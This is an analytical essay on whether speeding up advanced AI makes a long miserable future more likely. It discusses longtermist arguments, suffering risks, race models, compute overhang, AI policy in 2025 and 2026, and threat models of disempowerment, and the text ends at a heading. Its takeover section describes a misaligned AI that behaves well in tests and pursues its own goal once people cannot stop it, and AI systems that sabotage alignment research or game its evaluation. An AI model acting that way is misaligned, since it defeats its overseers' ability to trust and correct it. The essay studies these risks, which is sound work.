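# Would speeding up advanced AI raise or lower the risk of a long miserable future?

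## What a long miserable future is, and why the pace of AI may affect it

A long miserable future is a very long future in which most lives hold more suffering than good. Philosophers treat it as one of the worst ways human history could go, and on many views it is worse than early human extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people could cause suffering on an enormous scale, but could also prevent it. Governments and companies have some influence over when such systems arrive. An acceleration policy is a government or company decision that makes advanced AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would. For example, a government might drop a licensing rule, or a company might shorten the tests it runs before a release. Would such a policy make a long miserable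 future more or less likely?

The question comes out of a dispute about longtermism, the view that the most urgent global priorities are to secure a long future for humanity, and perhaps for sentient life more generally, and to improve the lives in that future. Longtermists argue that far more people could live in the future than live now, so even a tiny increase in the chance of a good future can be worth more, on average, than certain help for a few people today. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew illustrates this with invented figures in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022). Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness adds about seven thousand years of ordinary life, while a donation that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred thousand adds about a billion years of excellent human life in expectation (each outcome's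 value multiplied by its probability, then added up). Longtermists disagree about what makes a future good. Some count only human pleasure and pain, some include animals, and some add goods besides pleasure. But on Pettigrew's account, they agree that people ought to do whatever produces the most good in expectation.

Extinction looks terrible from this standpoint because it would prevent all those future lives. Pettigrew accepts nearly all of the longtermist's argument, then asks what else could happen over a billion years.

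### Four futures

He divides the possibilities into four. The probabilities below are his illustrations and he does not offer them as forecasts.

| Future | What happens | Assumed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy | Humanity survives for a billion years, with about 10 billion people alive at any time, and nearly all of them live lives of extraordinary pleasure and fulfilment | 1 in 100,000 |
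| Mediocre or medium-length | A catch-all: a billion years of mixed and often mediocre lives, or a shorter run of happier ones | just under 99 in 100 |
| Early extinction | Humanity dies out within a century, and life stays mediocre until then | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable | Humanity survives as long and in the same numbers as in the long happy future, but the vast majority live in unremitting pain | 1 in 10 million |

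The first and last rows each contain 10 billion people for a billion years, or 10¹⁹ years of human life. Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so the long miserable future is exactly as bad as the long happy one is good. He also assumes that the miserable future is a hundred times less likely. Longtermists usually defend that sort of ratio by pointing to the rise in human well-being over the past thousand years, and Pettigrew does not dispute it. But a thousand-year trend is weak evidence about a billion years with machines that can farm, fight and keep order, because the rulers of the past thousand years all depended on other people to do those jobs.

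Pettigrew tentatively suggests only one example of a long miserable future, in which a small oligarchy keeps most people as slaves. Such a society would be hard to sustain for a billion years. Many societies have relied on slavery, but the masters in this one would have to survive every revolt and succession dispute, and no generation of them could decide to free the slaves. Misery on this scale therefore needs a continuing cause and something that prevents anyone from ending it.

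Sotala and Gloor argue by analogy that a future with people in it can be worse than one without them. Many people believe that some fates are worse than death for an individual. In one survey that Sotala and Gloor cite, a majority of seriously ill hospital patients said this of being unable to get out of bed, or of needing a feeding tube to live. The patients were judging conditions they might face, and people often see such conditions differently once they live with them. If a happy life counts as plus one, an unhappy life as minus one and nonexistence as zero, then a world where unhappy lives outnumber happy ones scores below an empty world. A critic can reject this arithmetic by holding that the existence of thinking, moral beings is good in itself, however they live. Pettigrew replies that people matter in this way because of what they can do, such as loving one another or making art,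 and that in the long miserable future they never get to do these things. His reply is persuasive for a future as bleak as the one he describes, but it becomes less persuasive as the misery becomes less complete.

Extinction would prevent a long miserable future, so Pettigrew argues that risk-averse longtermists may have to favour hastening extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that the realistic ways of hastening extinction, including faster AI, would also make a long miserable future more likely, because advanced AI might take power from people without killing them.

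### Whose misery counts

Pettigrew's model counts only human lives, which is the narrow reading of a long miserable future. A wider reading counts every sentient being, including animals and digital minds (computer systems that have experiences, if such systems are possible).

Pettigrew thinks the wider reading barely affects his argument. If the extra beings multiply the value of all four futures by the same factor, the ranking of the options stays the same. If the extra beings are AIs that exist in the long futures but not in the extinction future, the best future gets better and the worst gets worse, which strengthens the risk-averse case for extinction. Both points hold for the kind of extinction he has in mind, a peaceful and painless one that leaves no successors.

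If AI systems kill all humans, the systems themselves may carry on, perhaps for a very long time and in very large numbers. The chance of a long miserable future then drops to zero on the narrow reading, because no humans remain, but not on the wide reading, because the surviving systems might have experiences and those experiences might be bad. Wild animals might also survive. The wide reading was harmless on the assumption that few artificial minds exist after extinction, but that assumption fails if AI causes the extinction.

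The wide reading also undermines the historical argument for optimism. Pettigrew himself observes that while human well-being has risen, the average well-being of livestock has plummeted and their numbers have soared, so someone who counts farm animals cannot call the past few centuries plain progress. A future in which ten billion people flourish would also count as miserable if they kept a much larger population of animals or digital minds in bad conditions. An acceleration policy therefore needs a separate judgement under each reading, and the judgement under the wide reading depends on whether a computer system can suffer, which nobody yet knows how to establish.

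### Extinction, disempowerment, lock-in and s-risk

Writers on AI often call the worst outcomes existential risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Sotala and Gloor quote, covers both the annihilation of intelligent life originating on Earth and a permanent, drastic loss of its potential. That category is too broad for a question about misery, because it includes some outcomes with a great deal of suffering and others with none.

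**Extinction** here means the death of all humans within about a century, whether or not AI systems keep running. If an engineered virus killed everyone in 2060, the deaths might be horrible, but they would be over within months or years, and no long period of human misery could follow.

**Disempowerment** is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future. AI systems could run the economy, the courts and the armies, with nobody able to overrule them, and still keep people healthy, well fed and amused. Many would call this a catastrophe, with some reason, but the people would not be miserable. Misery can also occur without disempowerment. In Pettigrew's oligarchy, most people have no say, but humans are still in charge.

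**Lock-in** is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that has become practically impossible to reverse. The standard example is permanent totalitarianism, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh name as a threat to the long-run future. People under such a regime would probably live badly. But lock-in can also be something few people would object to, such as the abolition of slavery becoming irreversible.

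**S-risk**, short for suffering risk, is a risk of far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. An example would be a civilisation that used trillions of digital minds as workers and kept them in constant distress. Sotala and Gloor include cases where only a fraction of a very large population suffers, so an s-risk can come true even in a future where most lives are good. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those minds lived in torment (an invented proportion), the sufferers would number 10¹⁶, a million times the population in Pettigrew's futures, and the civilisation as a whole might still be happy. Their closest term for a long miserable future is a pan-generational net suffering outcome, in which mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones among all the people who will ever live.

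Extinction, disempowerment and lock-in can therefore each occur without a long miserable future, but the last two could make one more likely. People who have lost control of their affairs cannot repair a bad situation, and a bad situation that nobody can reverse persists. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh say little about how much more likely long misery becomes. Their only reason for thinking that faster AI raises the risk, given in a single clause, is that AI might disempower humanity even if it does not cause extinction. Disempowerment may well lead to misery in some cases, but showing this requires an argument about what goals the systems in control would have and what use they would have for people or other minds.

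### Where AI stands in late 2026

This question matters in practice because AI is advancing quickly and people can influence its pace. In November 2026 several organisations published evidence on how much AI now speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its central finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research, but warns that this share is very uncertain. Human researchers still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants.

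Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The index behind the headline figure consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and METR concedes that the index may overstate the real improvement.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, released fuller data and reported a more modest result. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the success rate of its AI agents working alone on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models improve, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

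METR's tests of publicly available models show similarly uneven results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths than the benchmark charts suggest, and that the gap widens every month. He may be right about the gap, but a success rate that doubles in seven months on OpenAI's own research tasks is still fast.

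If AI does a growing share of AI research, each advance can bring the next one sooner, so an early decision to speed up or slow down would affect everything that comes after it. People with the power to make such decisions already disagree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump opposed it.

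### The order of judgement

The first step in judging how an acceleration policy affects the risk of a long miserable future is to identify what it speeds up, since "faster AI" can mean more computing power, earlier public release or quicker safety research. The next is to determine whether the change makes people more likely to lose power permanently. Whether it makes vast suffering more likely is a separate question, because people can be powerless but comfortable, and vast suffering can also happen under human rulers.

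Delaying advanced AI needs as much scrutiny as speeding it up, because wars, pandemics and tyrannies continue while the world waits for safer machines, and some of them could themselves lead to a long miserable future. One can then combine the effects of speed and delay to estimate how speeding up AI changes the chance of such a future, first for humans alone and then for all sentient beings.

That estimate is the test for the argument for hastening extinction, and for a related argument that an early, smaller AI disaster might avert a larger one. The last step is to compare any change of pace with measures aimed at the causes of misery. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh favour such measures, including work against permanent totalitarianism and factory farming. These measures could lower the risk whether advanced AI arrives early or late.

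## Work out what the policy speeds up

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, an AI Action Plan with more than ninety proposals. Some would help companies build data centres faster. Others would put existing AI models into more government offices, tighten the limits on selling chips to China, or pay for research into how the models work inside. People call all of this speeding up AI, though a new data centre and a chatbot in a government office affect the long-run future differently, and that research may well make the future safer. An acceleration policy can change at least five things, and each raises a separate question.

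| What may change | Question to ask about the policy |
|---|---|
| Date of arrival | When would AI first reach a named ability, such as doing all the work of an AI researcher, with the policy and without it? |
| Length of the dangerous passage | How much time would people have between that ability and systems they can no longer oversee? |
| Lead | How many months ahead of its nearest rival would the front-running company or country be? |
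| Ability relative to safety work | When the new ability arrives, would developers have better or worse ways of testing and controlling it? |
| Use of existing systems | Who could do something with today's models that they cannot do now? |

A policy can change when advanced AI arrives without changing how fast it develops afterward, or the reverse. Suppose AI would match human AI researchers at the start of 2030 and escape human oversight a year later (both dates are invented). One policy brings both events forward by two years. People lose two years of preparation, but they still have a year between the events to study the new systems and react. Another policy leaves the first date unchanged but brings the loss of oversight forward to the spring of 2030, so people have only a few months to study the systems and react.

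Which of these is worse depends on how much people can learn before the systems arrive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, an extra month during the dangerous period is worth more than one before it. But his company grew rich in the years when he thinks slowing down made little sense. His argument also applies mainly to laboratory work. Legislators and treaty negotiators need time too, and they could have used those years without a dangerous model to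 experiment on.

A longer lead can make AI development safer by leaving time for tests. A company that is a year ahead, unlike one that is two weeks ahead, can spend three months on tests and stay in front. But a long lead may also let a company or government gain power over everyone else, so the risk depends on who is ahead and what they would do with the time.

Using existing models more widely does not by itself make AI more capable. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a US national security memorandum gives the Department of War and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update how they buy AI, and urges them to adopt advanced models quickly from several suppliers. The agencies would be using models that companies had already built, but their payments would help fund the next generation, and officials who come to rely on AI may find it hard to give up.

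### Overhang, and the case for starting early

Speeding up one of these things might slow another. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, could arrive soon or late, and the takeoff, the passage from the first AGI to more powerful successors, could be fast or slow. Altman reports that many at OpenAI think an early arrival with a slow takeoff is the safest of the four combinations. His reasons for preferring an early arrival are that coordination seems easier and that a smaller compute overhang seems to make a slow takeoff more likely.

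An overhang is unused computing power or know-how that lets AI abilities jump once a restraint ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and that for four years a government bans any training run larger than today's largest. Chipmakers keep producing, so by the end there are enough chips for a run 16 times as large. Researchers also learn to get four times as much out of each chip. When the ban ends, a developer can train a system with the equivalent of 64 times the old limit. Without the ban, people would have met the systems in between one at a time and could have found the faults in each. The ban delays advanced AI by some years, but it also shortens the transition from today's systems to advanced ones.

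Altman argues the opposite. If a company trains the largest model it can as early as it can, it uses up the slack in available chips and has to wait for new ones before training a much larger model, so abilities grow in small steps.

This works only if early progress doesn't make the chip supply grow much faster, and if chips limit progress more than ideas do during the dangerous period. Events in 2025 and 2026 count against both assumptions.

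Early success brought in customers and investors, and the companies spent the money on more computing power. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer Zvi repeats a critic's list of Anthropic's actions that includes deals for $500 billion in compute. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Companies that spend on this scale presumably leave few chips idle, so in that respect Altman was right. But the boom has also increased total capacity each year, because it has paid for chips and data centres that would not exist if AI had started later and more quietly.

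METR estimates that AI itself accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests that progress in ideas can speed up without a matching increase in hardware. The estimate is very uncertain, and researchers still need chips to run experiments. But if it is even roughly right, a shortage of chips will not guarantee a slow takeoff.

Altman's defenders can reply that a later start would have made the transition to advanced AI even faster. Nobody can test this, but without the boom that followed ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, there would probably have been far fewer AI chips, and so less computing power for a sudden jump in capabilities.

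Altman's optimism was also conditional. He wrote that safety and capability research often have to advance together, but that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must rise. Amodei's September 2026 essay suggests that it has not risen enough, since he wants to slow capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI in 2023 to an oil company that keeps drilling while promising to do everything right at some indefinite point in the future. The comparison is harsh, but OpenAI had named no date or test that would make it change course.

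The overhang argument is more useful for deciding how to slow down than whether to speed up. With so much computing capacity under construction, a rule that stopped large training runs but not construction would create the overhang that Altman feared. Limiting the number of chips would create a smaller overhang, although know-how would still accumulate. Any assessment of a slowdown should therefore consider what would continue to accumulate during it.

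### Why rivals cut corners

Altman's other reason was coordination, which matters because a developer in a close race has a motive to skimp on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, so everyone else depends on a choice that one team makes under pressure from its rivals.

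A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how able any team is, including itself. All the teams choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain from the cut is ε*se*/μ. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and loss are equal, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is 1 or more, they choose complete safety, *s* = 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

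Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own ability, and when every team knows everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ set to 1, so a team can gain as much from dropping all its precautions as from having the greatest possible ability.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
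|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

How the percentages change matters more than their values, which follow from the assumptions and don't measure the real chance of disaster. More rivals or more enmity raises the danger in every column. Knowledge raises it too, which is less obvious. When everyone knows everyone's ability, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead in ability divided by *e*. With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a 20% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance.

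More rivals can sometimes lower the risk. If skill matters much more than corner-cutting (μ = 4, *e* = 0.5) and each team knows only its own ability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

The model doesn't account for when the AI arrives. A policy that gives every team twice as many chips would make the AI arrive earlier, but in the model it would change the risk only if it also brought in new teams, narrowed the lead or increased the benefit of cutting corners. This helps correct the habit of treating speed itself as the danger. But the model is limited because, in reality, an earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research that all the teams could share.

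The model also gives every disaster the same value, zero, so it cannot distinguish extinction from a long miserable future. It assumes a single race with a single winner, but several companies now release new models within weeks of one another. The knowledge that increases danger in the model is about how capable the teams are. Knowledge about safety might make companies more careful, if outside inspectors could assure each one that its rivals were keeping their safety promises. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements that would let teams leave the race to the bottom together.

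### What the policies of 2025 and 2026 change

On the day it published the Action Plan, the White House issued an executive order on data-centre permits. President Trump told federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large projects, such as those that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, and to make federal land available for them. The administration claims in the plan that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Faster permits make advanced AI arrive sooner, but only once builders have finished the data centres and filled them with chips. They may also lengthen the American lead over China. They don't help safety work, and they increase the computing power that would accumulate if a government later stopped the largest training runs.

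Chip export rules mainly affect the US lead over China. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. But in December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants strict limits on both chips and equipment so that China cannot overtake the West if the West slows down. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose: MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security. Zvi also says that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls.

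Amodei's argument fits the race model well, since a leader with a comfortable margin can take more precautions. But export limits also cause resentment. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. In the model, if a policy doubles both the leader's margin and the enmity between the teams, the leader's safety level does not change. The case for export limits therefore depends on their increasing the margin proportionally more than the enmity, and on the leader using that margin to be more cautious.

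Officials can also use the same legal power to restrict the use of existing AI systems without changing the supply of chips, so a policy's name is a poor guide to what it changes. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a way around their safeguards. Zvi's *AI #173* reports that this shut the models down and that they were still unavailable a week later.

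The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, is about safety work. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The signatories call these steps critical to a safe future and say it may make sense to write them into law as the technology evolves, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord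 does not change when advanced AI arrives or how long the transition lasts. If the auditors are good, developers will have somewhat better controls when more capable systems arrive.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They argue that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that they were not asking for a slowdown yet, so the letter changes none of the five things for now. If the effort succeeds, governments could lengthen the dangerous passage when they see it coming. The signatories disagree about whether governments should. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny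 Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned response is better than a panicked one.

Amodei went further in September and asked for a slower pace now. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress; and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Inspection alone would not slow development, but it would let companies check that their rivals were keeping a promise to slow down. The agreements would lengthen the transition to advanced AI and give safety work more time. According to Alberto, Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

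At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while still rejecting a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The ban would delay the arrival of such AI indefinitely, at least in the United States, whereas Amodei mostly wants to change what happens before it arrives.

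### One policy, question by question

The most specific item in Amodei's outline would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a powerful new model before using it to develop a more advanced successor. Anthropic already observes its own 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety and security work. The acceleration policy here would be to reject the waiting period, or to repeal it if Congress passed it. To find the effects of that policy, it is easier to work out what the wait would do and then reverse the answers.

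The wait would delay advanced AI by less than its own length, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose the wait lasts 75 days, the old model makes research twice as fast as unaided people, and the new one makes it three times as fast (the speeds are invented). During the wait, the company completes 150 days' worth of unaided work instead of the 225 it could have completed with the new model. Once it is allowed to use the new model, it can make up the missing 75 days' worth in 25 days, so each generation of models arrives about 25 days late.

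The wait has more effect on the dangerous passage. Suppose that at a later stage the old model makes research three times as fast and the new one makes it ten times as fast. The same 75-day wait would then delay the company by about 52 days. In general, the delay equals the wait multiplied by the share of the new model's speed that the old model lacks. The delay is therefore short while progress is gradual, and nearly as long as the wait itself when a new model is far better at research than the last, which is when people most need time to study it. A fixed pause before every training run would not adjust in this way.

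The same property means that the wait puts whoever is in the lead at a greater disadvantage. Amodei estimates that the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely over six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the outline. With three generations a year and a delay of 52 days each, the United States would lose about five months of its lead every year, unless Chinese progress slowed too. It might slow somewhat, since Chinese developers learn from American models. Among American companies, the effect depends heavily on how the law is worded. Anthropic's own rule applies only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied it, a company in third place could use its new model immediately while the leader waited, which would make the race closer. The race model suggests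 that this would weaken the leader's precautions, unless other parts of the law enforced them.

Safety researchers would gain the most if the law kept Anthropic's exemption. They could use the new model for two or three months before anyone used it to build a stronger one. But Anthropic currently decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and outsiders cannot check whether it follows its own rule, as Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker*. Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators, who could check. Zvi reports that the companies have so far not given such evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If evaluators lack that access, a company could label ordinary capability research as safety work and lose very little time.

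The proposed wait would barely change the use of existing systems, because it applies to research on successors and companies could still sell the new model to the public. A rival could therefore buy access and use the model for its own AI research while the company that built it waited. Congress could prevent this by applying the wait to customers who develop advanced AI themselves.

A legislator who voted against a well-enforced waiting period would be choosing a somewhat earlier arrival of advanced AI and a longer American lead over China. That choice would also leave less time to study each new model, especially when a model is much better at AI research than its predecessor.

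## Check whether people would lose power for good

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only when the survivors have no realistic means of regaining their influence. A town that sells its waterworks to a private company, for example, hasn't permanently lost control of them if it can buy them back ten years later. Speeding up AI can make permanent disempowerment more likely, because people may hand over control sooner and have less time to notice the mistake and undo it.

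People could lose power for good in at least three ways. AI systems could take control suddenly, people could gradually hand it over because machines do everything better, or a few people could use obedient machines to rule everyone else. None of these would lead to a long miserable future without a further step.

### Sudden loss of control to AI

Most goals are easier for an AI system to reach with more money, computing power or influence, and harder to reach once someone has switched it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because the same intermediate steps help with very different final goals. A system with a goal its developers never intended might therefore do best by behaving well in tests and acting on the goal only when people could no longer stop it.

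*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers two reasons an AI system might not seek extreme power. The system's goal might be modest enough to reach without much power, or specialised methods might work better than gathering power in general. The paper argues that extreme power would still help with many open-ended goals, where there is always more to achieve. The danger therefore depends on what sort of goals training produces, which developers cannot yet reliably predict.

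Acceleration leaves less time for research on preventing such a takeover, and, as Amodei argues, losing that time late in development does more harm than losing it early. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of safety research is worth one unit on weak systems and five on nearly dangerous ones. Bringing the whole sequence forward by two years would lose two units. Keeping the starting date but cutting the last stage from twelve months to four would lose more than three. Early delay is therefore counterproductive if it leads to a rushed final stage.

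Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, can also argue that AI systems will do much of the safety research. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought imagines millions of AI systems working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. If these systems are aligned well enough to do the work honestly, each improvement makes the next one easier. Otherwise, they may sabotage the research or produce results that are rated highly but don't solve the problem. This argument for speed holds only if the systems that begin the work are already fairly trustworthy, and developers in a hurry are less likely to have made them so.

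The usual argument for expecting an AI takeover includes no reason for the AI to keep billions of people alive and in pain for a billion years. People occupy land, use energy and might try to regain control, so an AI indifferent to them would have reason to kill them or let them die. An AI that gave human life even a little weight could keep people comfortable with a trivial share of its resources. Lasting human misery requires an AI whose goal involves keeping people in painful conditions. This might happen in a near miss, where an AI's goals come close to human values but go wrong in a harmful way. On the narrow reading, then, a sudden takeover is far more likely to lead to extinction than to long misery, though on the wide reading, surviving digital minds could still suffer.

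### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power even if no AI system ever tried to take it. The paper gives two explanations for why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also run on human work, so whoever is in charge has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If machines take over the work, that reason disappears, and Kulveit and colleagues expect deliberate steering to weaken too.

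In the economy, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and workers have received about 60% of that output for over a century. Companies sell coffee to people because people have wages to spend. Once AI does the work, people no longer earn those wages. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions lose business to firms that do not, and more production serves other automated firms. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. People could get richer for years, and so see no reason to object, just before they lost their leverage.

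David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that draws its revenue from AI companies would resemble an oil state, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without bargaining with taxpayers. With an automated police force, it would also no longer run the risk of officers refusing to fire on a crowd.

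The cultural part is the least familiar. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex. If AI systems write, pass on and read most of the world's material, a belief that is ruinous for people could spread without human believers.

A remedy in one of these areas can increase the danger in another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would replace lost wages. But everyone would then rely on the state for income, and the state would no longer need them.

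#### Objections and replies

Davidson thinks the economic argument fails as stated. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If AI systems do earn wages, cheap copying would push their pay down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. He expects a few people to become enormously rich, which is different from everyone losing power.

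Duvenaud answers with the example of English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. In a passage that his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, quotes, he points out that they owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed the new source of wealth. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, he also discusses how property rights themselves could erode. The owners Davidson describes would have one advantage over the aristocrats, since they could tell a superhuman AI to invest for them. But Davidson's argument applies only to people who own something.

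Davidson also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of the main AI companies, would lose power if their AI systems were truthful and obedient. For that to happen, a few dozen people would have to receive accurate warnings and still fail to agree. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Duvenaud replies that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as with the First World War. He also doubts that governments would let ordinary citizens have AI that served them fully, because it could help organise a protest or a coup. Officials might keep the obedient AI for themselves and give citizens a restricted version.

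Davidson also tries to build the strongest version of the thesis. In his scenario, about twenty AI companies and several power blocs compete. Their systems do not seek power but are not quite aligned, and anyone who wants to keep up must use systems that return a little value and divert over 99% to worthless ends. People adopt ideologies that excuse the arrangement, such as the belief that AI is humanity's rightful successor. He finds the story coherent but unlikely, partly because cultures often change as older generations die, and he expects people in that future to live very long lives, which would slow that change.

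In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the feedback in these scenarios only ever makes matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people would fight back, and borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. He is probably right to expect resistance, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right about leverage, strikes will work only while employers need workers, and mutinies only while the army needs soldiers. Jedlička also expects major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, and a frightened government may respond by automating its police.

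*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, says that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that taxes can redistribute what the machines earn. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but worry that politicians will ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Davidson would welcome this if the systems were well aligned, since human politicians are often selfish and incompetent. That is reasonable, but voters would need a way to detect bad advice, and officials who still had to obey them.

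#### Speed, and the step to misery

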